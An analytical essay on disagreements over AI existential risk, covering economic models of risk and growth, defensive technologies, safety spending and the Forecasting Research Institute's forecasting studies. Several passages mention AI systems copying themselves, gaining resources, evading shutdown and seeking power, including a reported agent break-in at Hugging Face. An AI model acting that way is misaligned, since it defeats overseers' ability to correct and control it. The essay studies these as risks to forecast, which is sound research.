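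As people get richer, v rises, and at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile. How soon that happens depends on γ.

| Annual risk | γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | Today's | 0% |

The last column shows the total risk that people with given preferences should be willing to accept, so the 33% is not a forecast. Jones made up the annual risks for illustration. If AI also helps people live longer, they should accept considerably more risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

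In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a γ above 1 means that as people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption. This makes Jones cautious about AI, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth depends on it. The conclusions differ because Jones assumes the world is safe without AI, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it already contains dangers that only further progress can remove. Whether AI is worth a given risk therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it.

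### An example with both kinds of risk

Suppose existing dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, and new technology will end them in 100 years. Reaching that point requires one dangerous step, such as building powerful AI, which has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.999^100 × 0.95 = 14%.

Now suppose people go faster and get there in 50 years, but their haste raises the risk of the dangerous step to 8%. The total falls to

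1 − 0.999^50 × 0.92 = 12.5%.

Acceleration helps here, although it makes the most dangerous moment worse. It stops helping once the risk of the step passes about 9.6%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the existing dangers.

| Existing hazard per year | Total risk at normal speed | Highest step risk at which halving the wait still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 9.6% |
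| 0.5% | 42% | 26% |

Ord's estimates for everything except AI work out to roughly 0.09% a year, close to the middle row. Someone who shares his view of pandemics and unforeseen inventions could favour developing AI faster even if haste nearly doubled the risk from AI. Someone who thinks the other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, are tiny should accept almost no extra risk from AI to escape them sooner. They can still want AI quickly because it would make life better, but they have little basis for arguing that it would make people safer.

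The example also assumes that powerful AI would end the other dangers. If AI left half of them in place, or made engineered pandemics easier, there would be less reason to hurry.

### Choosing which technologies to speed up

People who support differential technological development hope to avoid this trade-off by speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. Collier told Crawford that effective altruists worry mainly about advanced AI and gene synthesis, and that many of the remedies require more technology rather than restraint alone.

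Vitalik Buterin called a similar idea "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and he prefers ones that don't require a central authority. The name plays on e/acc, but Buterin does not want to speed up everything. In a January 2025 follow-up, he proposed that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

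One way to judge in advance whether a technology is protective is to ask what would happen if both attackers and defenders had it. A lamp that disinfects air is of little use to an attacker, but a tool that finds flaws in software helps whichever side uses it first. Some research meant to protect people may help attackers more than defenders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has argued against searching for animal viruses that could cause pandemics, because a confirmed list would show terrorists which viruses to make.

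Crawford agrees that people can and should steer technology, but he thinks it is hard to know which inventions will do more good than harm, or which programmes will produce them. He hears many people recommend differential development in the abstract, but few analyse what to do in a specific field. Without that analysis, he says, the idea quickly turns into general calls to slow or stop progress, which he thinks is happening with AI. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, however, he accepted short moratoriums on particular research while scientists work out safety problems, as they had already done once or twice in genetics.

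One reply to him gave the kind of specific case he asks for. Better defences, universal genetic sequencing or AI may be ready to stop a biological attack that could kill most of humanity if the ability to carry one out comes later. The writer still thought that attempts to discourage dangerous research had to be narrow and compete for money with safer laboratories and better law enforcement.

The two movements agree most readily on specific tools. Collier told friends that progress advocates would probably fund research on far-ultraviolet light because colds and flu make people less productive. About two days later, Crawford posted the same argument. Effective altruists want the same technology as a defence against engineered pandemics. Crawford also supports advanced wastewater monitoring and SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, even though these do little about everyday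 problems.

All three exist, but none is yet a reliable defence. Far-ultraviolet lamps with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres kill airborne microbes and barely penetrate human skin. In 2022, British researchers found that the lamps cut the level of a live bacterium in the air of a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Companies sell the lamps, but few buildings have them, and installers have to manage the ozone the lamps produce.

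The United States has monitored wastewater nationally since 2020, mostly for known germs. Finding an unknown virus requires broader genetic sequencing, which costs more and is less sensitive. If cases double every three days, as they did early in the Covid pandemic, detecting a virus when one person in a thousand has caught it, rather than one in a hundred, gives about ten more days of warning.

Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. In 2024, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That October, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, although an update then caught most of the new versions. Attackers can look for a supplier that does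 not screen, so voluntary screening protects people much less than the market share of participating suppliers suggests.

### How much targeted work can achieve

The guess in the 2021 forum thread was that AI safety researchers as a group might remove about three percentage points of existential risk. That is plausible only to someone who starts with a high estimate. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord thinks, the researchers would have to remove less than a third of it. They can't remove three points if the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction. People who give low estimates may therefore seem sceptical about safety research when they only think there is little risk for it to remove.

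In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a much lower risk and still favours large spending. He counts only people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Across his simulations, the best level of spending averages above 8% of output, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most of them. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

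No measurements support his assumptions about effectiveness. His formula implies that spending 15.8% of output would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, and that spending 1% would lower it only to about 0.97%. So his case for spending depends more on how much people value their lives than on a claim that safety work is very effective.

Gan's scenario depends much more on how effective safety research is. Without any protection, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the permitted monthly risk, so safety research has to halve that risk almost six times. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, this takes 17 months with all the company's computing power. The company has 30 months, including the year a rival would need to catch up. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.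 Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity.

| Source of the estimate | What people do | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the 2021 forum thread | The work of all AI safety researchers | About 3 percentage points lower |
| Jones's central case | Spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years | From 1% to about 0.67% |
| Gan's scenario | Do safety research first, then develop AI | From 75% to 8% |
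| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration | Jump ten years ahead in all technology | From 35% to about 34% |

None of these figures is a measurement. Their main use is to show how much the assumed starting risk and the assumed productivity matter.

Longtermists also favour targeted work because the world spends so little on it. A commenter in the same forum thread adds that only a small part of general economic growth goes to the most dangerous activities or to preventing disaster, so money aimed directly at those areas has far more effect. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulations. If each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, an extra dollar reduces risk a hundred times as much when the total is $100 million as when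 it is $10 billion.

A field's small size is a good reason to expect high returns from early work, provided the problem is solvable, but a field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. The argument has also become weaker for AI because the leading companies now put far more staff and computing power into safety than they did in 2021.

More money for safety work could also do harm. In the thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter on Jones's paper pointed out that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. For instance, better control of a model makes it more useful as well as safer, which may encourage companies to build stronger ones. Estimates of the effect of safety work therefore have to allow for some chance that it raises the risk.

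### Nuclear power and the cost of precaution

Progress advocates fear that precautions against AI will do more harm than AI itself, and their usual example is nuclear power. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, because coal smoke kills people every day. Yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. In a 2019 study of Japan, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that closing reactors after Fukushima killed more people than the accident, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less in cold weather.

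Regulation was one of several causes of the American slowdown. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, gas became cheap, and companies managed some projects badly. Collier agrees with Crawford that overregulation did serious damage, and concludes that people who warn about a real risk can't easily control how strongly the public reacts. She also thinks competent regulators have been good for the aviation industry.

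Nuclear power shows that excessive caution can kill people and last for decades. It is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because even the worst reactor accident could not threaten humanity's survival. The length of a delay matters a great deal in deciding whether a precaution against AI is worthwhile. If faster AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a two-year delay would lead to two million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.025% chance of extinction. Even if the risk of extinction from AI is only 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed a fifteenth of that risk.

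If the two-year delay turned into 40 years, as Crawford fears, it would do as much harm as a 0.5% chance of extinction. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' figure and counted only people alive now should then reject the delay, even if it removed the risk from AI completely, but someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could still support it.

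## How the disagreement has been tested and could be tested better

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had not converged after four months of argument, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

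### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants worked together. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap does not show how common either view is.

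The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Like the tournament's definitions, this one leaves out permanent rule by machines over a large human population.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them put questions to specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

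| Chance by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, median | 32% | 1% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out, so the news explains much of even this small change. The last row of the table also rules out the simple explanation that the sceptics only doubted AI could hunt down the last few survivors.

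The two groups also understood each other, at least by the fairly low standard of being able to summarise each other's arguments. In a survey afterwards, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Some participants complained that their opponents had missed the point, but most said they were satisfied with the other group.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't reliably change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run studies together that showed when each side's intuition held, but nobody in the AI project could run the experiment that mattered. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published that project in *Risk Analysis* as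 *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

### What makes a question worth asking

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but forecasters can say how they would revise it if some earlier event happened. This is called conditional forecasting. An event is a useful crux between two people if they give it different probabilities and would both change their estimates of the risk after learning whether it happened.

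Suppose an alarming view of AI gives some event a 60% chance by 2030, and a reassuring view gives it 20%. If someone believes the alarming view with probability p and the event happens, Bayes' rule gives their new probability as

0.6p / (0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)).

If the event happens by the end of 2030, it is equally strong evidence for both people and should triple each one's odds. A person who started at 50% should move to 75%, and a person who started at 5% should move to about 14%. If 2030 passes without the event, they should instead fall to 33% and 2.6%. They still end up far apart in either case.

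Now suppose the alarming view implies a 20% risk of catastrophe and the reassuring one 0.1%.

| Belief in the alarming view at the start | Risk now | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.0 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

The warning widens the gap between the two estimates in percentage points but shrinks their ratio from about nine to about five. A few uneventful years narrow the gap and raise the ratio. So people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still seem, on one of these measures, to disagree more than before.

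### How much the cruxes were worth

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much they could expect each answer to change a person's forecast, as a share of what that person would learn from being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The table gives medians for some of the most and least valuable questions.

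| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
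| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| The US requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are small even for the best questions. They are somewhat higher for the question that mattered most to each participant, with a median of 5% among the concerned participants and 10% among the sceptics.

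The two sides' probabilities for required testing were among the furthest apart, but the question was useless as a crux because the median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate of the risk either way. Both sides gave a solution to alignment a 5% chance. It would have lowered the median concerned forecast to 2% but left the median sceptic's forecast unchanged. Faster American economic growth was useless as a crux for both sides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial collab*, one sceptic put the risk at 3% with or without a cyberattack that killed or injured a hundred people.

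Among questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's most valuable one was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The likely reason is that when a careful person who shares your outlook becomes alarmed, there is probably new evidence that would alarm you too. Neither group trusted the other side's authorities nearly as much. If the five researchers did not become less worried, one concerned participant would raise their forecast from 30% to about 34%, while the sceptic paired with them would stay near zero.

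The possible finding about copying and evading shutdown had the largest expected effect in bringing the sides together. For a typical pair, with the aliases Yael (concerned, 22.9%) and Blake (sceptical, 0.2%), learning whether it was true would be expected to close about one percentage point of the gap, or 5%. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if it came and 19.4% if it didn't. Weighted by Yael's odds, those forecasts must average 22.9%, Yael's starting estimate, because anyone who expects evidence to lower their estimate should lower it already. Blake gave the finding only a 15% chance, and on those odds Yael's forecast should fall to about 21% on average. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is.

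A question about very fast economic growth looked promising but failed because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Of all the questions, this one was worth the most to the concerned group, at 9%. But ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about AI, eight said less, and four said neither. Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and others that the dangerous systems had arrived.

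### Longer horizons and the burden of proof

Despite their different headline figures, both sides thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and they gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

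The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including a halving of the population and a collapse in life satisfaction.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. Over a thousand years the two groups almost agree, though partly because the question includes disasters milder than extinction. Someone can evidently give a low estimate for this century and still be quite pessimistic about the next few, as Cowen is. The timing also matters for policy, because a danger that arrives in 2300 leaves many generations to prepare.

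Several sceptics called even their own figures too high for comfort. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups still disagreed about the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, when other large mammals had done so badly beside humans.

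One concerned participant described this as a choice between two lists. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must all go right for it to survive. With four items on each list and a 50% chance for each item, the sceptics' method gives a risk of 6% and the concerned group's method gives 94%. The estimate depends mostly on which list a forecaster chooses to write, and no forecasting question about 2030 tests that choice directly. Demonstrations come closest to testing it, because the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would revise their estimates if they saw AI systems do dangerous things.

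### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and sub-questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

| What AI achieved | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it | Ratio |
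|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Each ratio shows how strongly a result favours the experts' picture of AI progress. The four results aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved, so multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, overstates the evidence. A combined ratio of around three is more reasonable, and it applies only to beliefs about the pace of AI, which explain a small part of the gap in risk estimates.

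The experts were not more accurate than the superforecasters overall. On climate technology, the experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

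Across all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields was not statistically significant. Every correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. These results are evidence against the claim, from either side, that the better forecasters have already settled the matter. The test is weak, however, because few of the questions had much to do with catastrophe. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change.

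People can forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a later survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The survey was fairly close on most other benchmarks, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Good forecasts of test scores a year ahead are useful for planning, but people on both sides of the argument about risk can make them.

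### Tests that could come in by 2030

The table below lists events that people could observe by about 2030. The 2023 figures are medians from the adversarial collaboration, and the 2022 figures come from the tournament's experts and superforecasters. No one has asked longtermists and progress advocates for their odds on the events in the last three rows, so those predictions are inferred from their general arguments.

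| Subject | Event by about 2030 | Higher-risk side | Lower-risk side | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 9% | 1% | 2022 |
| Pace of AI research | The computing power needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 2023 |
| Pace of AI research | Unasked, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 2% | 2023 |
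| Control failure, moderate | A developer tries to disable an AI that cost over $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2023 |
| Control failure, serious | Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 2023 |
| Control failure, deadly | AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the later one worse | 5% | 0.25% | 2023 |
| Institutional response | The US requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 10% | 2023 |
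| Institutional response | The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | 25% | 15% | 2023 |
| Misuse of biology | A new laboratory trial finds that AI clearly helps novices to make viruses | Likely | Less likely | Inferred |
| Misuse of biology | Someone uses AI to help cause an epidemic | Unlikely, but a serious possibility | Very unlikely | Inferred |
| Uptake of defences | Nearly all suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders | Only if the law requires it | Plausible through customers and industry standards | Inferred |

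In the rows on institutions, the sceptics thought it far less likely than the concerned group did that testing would be required. This is surprising, because people with low estimates of risk might be expected to have more faith in government. Perhaps the sceptics expected fewer laws because they expected AI to cause less trouble. On a different question about regulation, which participants spent an hour on, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 50% against the concerned group's 36%.

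The moderate control failure may already have happened. Power-seeking, as the question defines it, includes hacking, which would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused training, but it is debatable whether that amounts to trying to disable the system. If it does, the failure has occurred, and the concerned group had thought it six times as likely as the sceptics had. Yet the median sceptic had said that such a failure would raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.2%.

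The serious control failure would be a much stronger test. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can be modelled as giving a 0.4% chance to a view on which the risk is 25%, and a 99.6% chance to a view on which there is no risk. The concerned group thought the failure 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, so seeing it happen should raise the sceptic's confidence in the high-risk view from 0.4% to about 9%, and their estimate of the risk to a little over 2%. The median sceptic said 1%, which is fairly close. A second, independent surprise of the same strength would raise confidence in the high-risk view from 9% to over 70%.

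In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did in early 2025. A more direct test would repeat the 2025 novice trial with current models, and with people who have some training.

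### Better ways of asking

An adversarial collaboration between longtermists and progress advocates would show whether superforecasters are a fair stand-in for progress advocates. Those who refuse to give a probability of catastrophe could still take part by saying which results would make them more or less worried. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. Someone might answer 5% for and 60% against, leaving 35% uncommitted, which would put the risk between 5% and 40%. If that range later narrowed, that would be progress even if nobody changed sides.

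Future studies should ask about permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The institute wants to ask about combinations of events, because one alarming result makes others more likely, and to try smaller groups that spend longer together. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Sorting arguments this way first would keep people from writing forecasting questions about differences in definitions or values.

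Following the same people for years would show who changes their mind and after what event, which the comparison between 2022 and 2026 could not. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's standing panel, launched in June 2025, completed three surveys within months, and its members wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

### Why the tests may not settle it

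People can fit many warnings into what they already believe. One sceptic, asked about a finding that models could copy themselves and evade shutdown, replied that the abilities might be very weak and that the news would prompt stronger safeguards. Some concerned participants said the same finding would reassure them, because it would mean the evaluations were working. Writing down the odds beforehand makes this reinterpretation harder, but people are not good at predicting their own reactions. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said two increasingly deadly AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on the question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

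This century also happens only once, so nobody can check an estimate of its risk as they could a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain, by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast. Suppose a person thinks the risk by 2100 is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, spread evenly over the years. If humanity reaches the end of 2030 without an existential catastrophe, their confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 50.1%. If humanity reaches 2100 without one, their confidence should rise to 52%.
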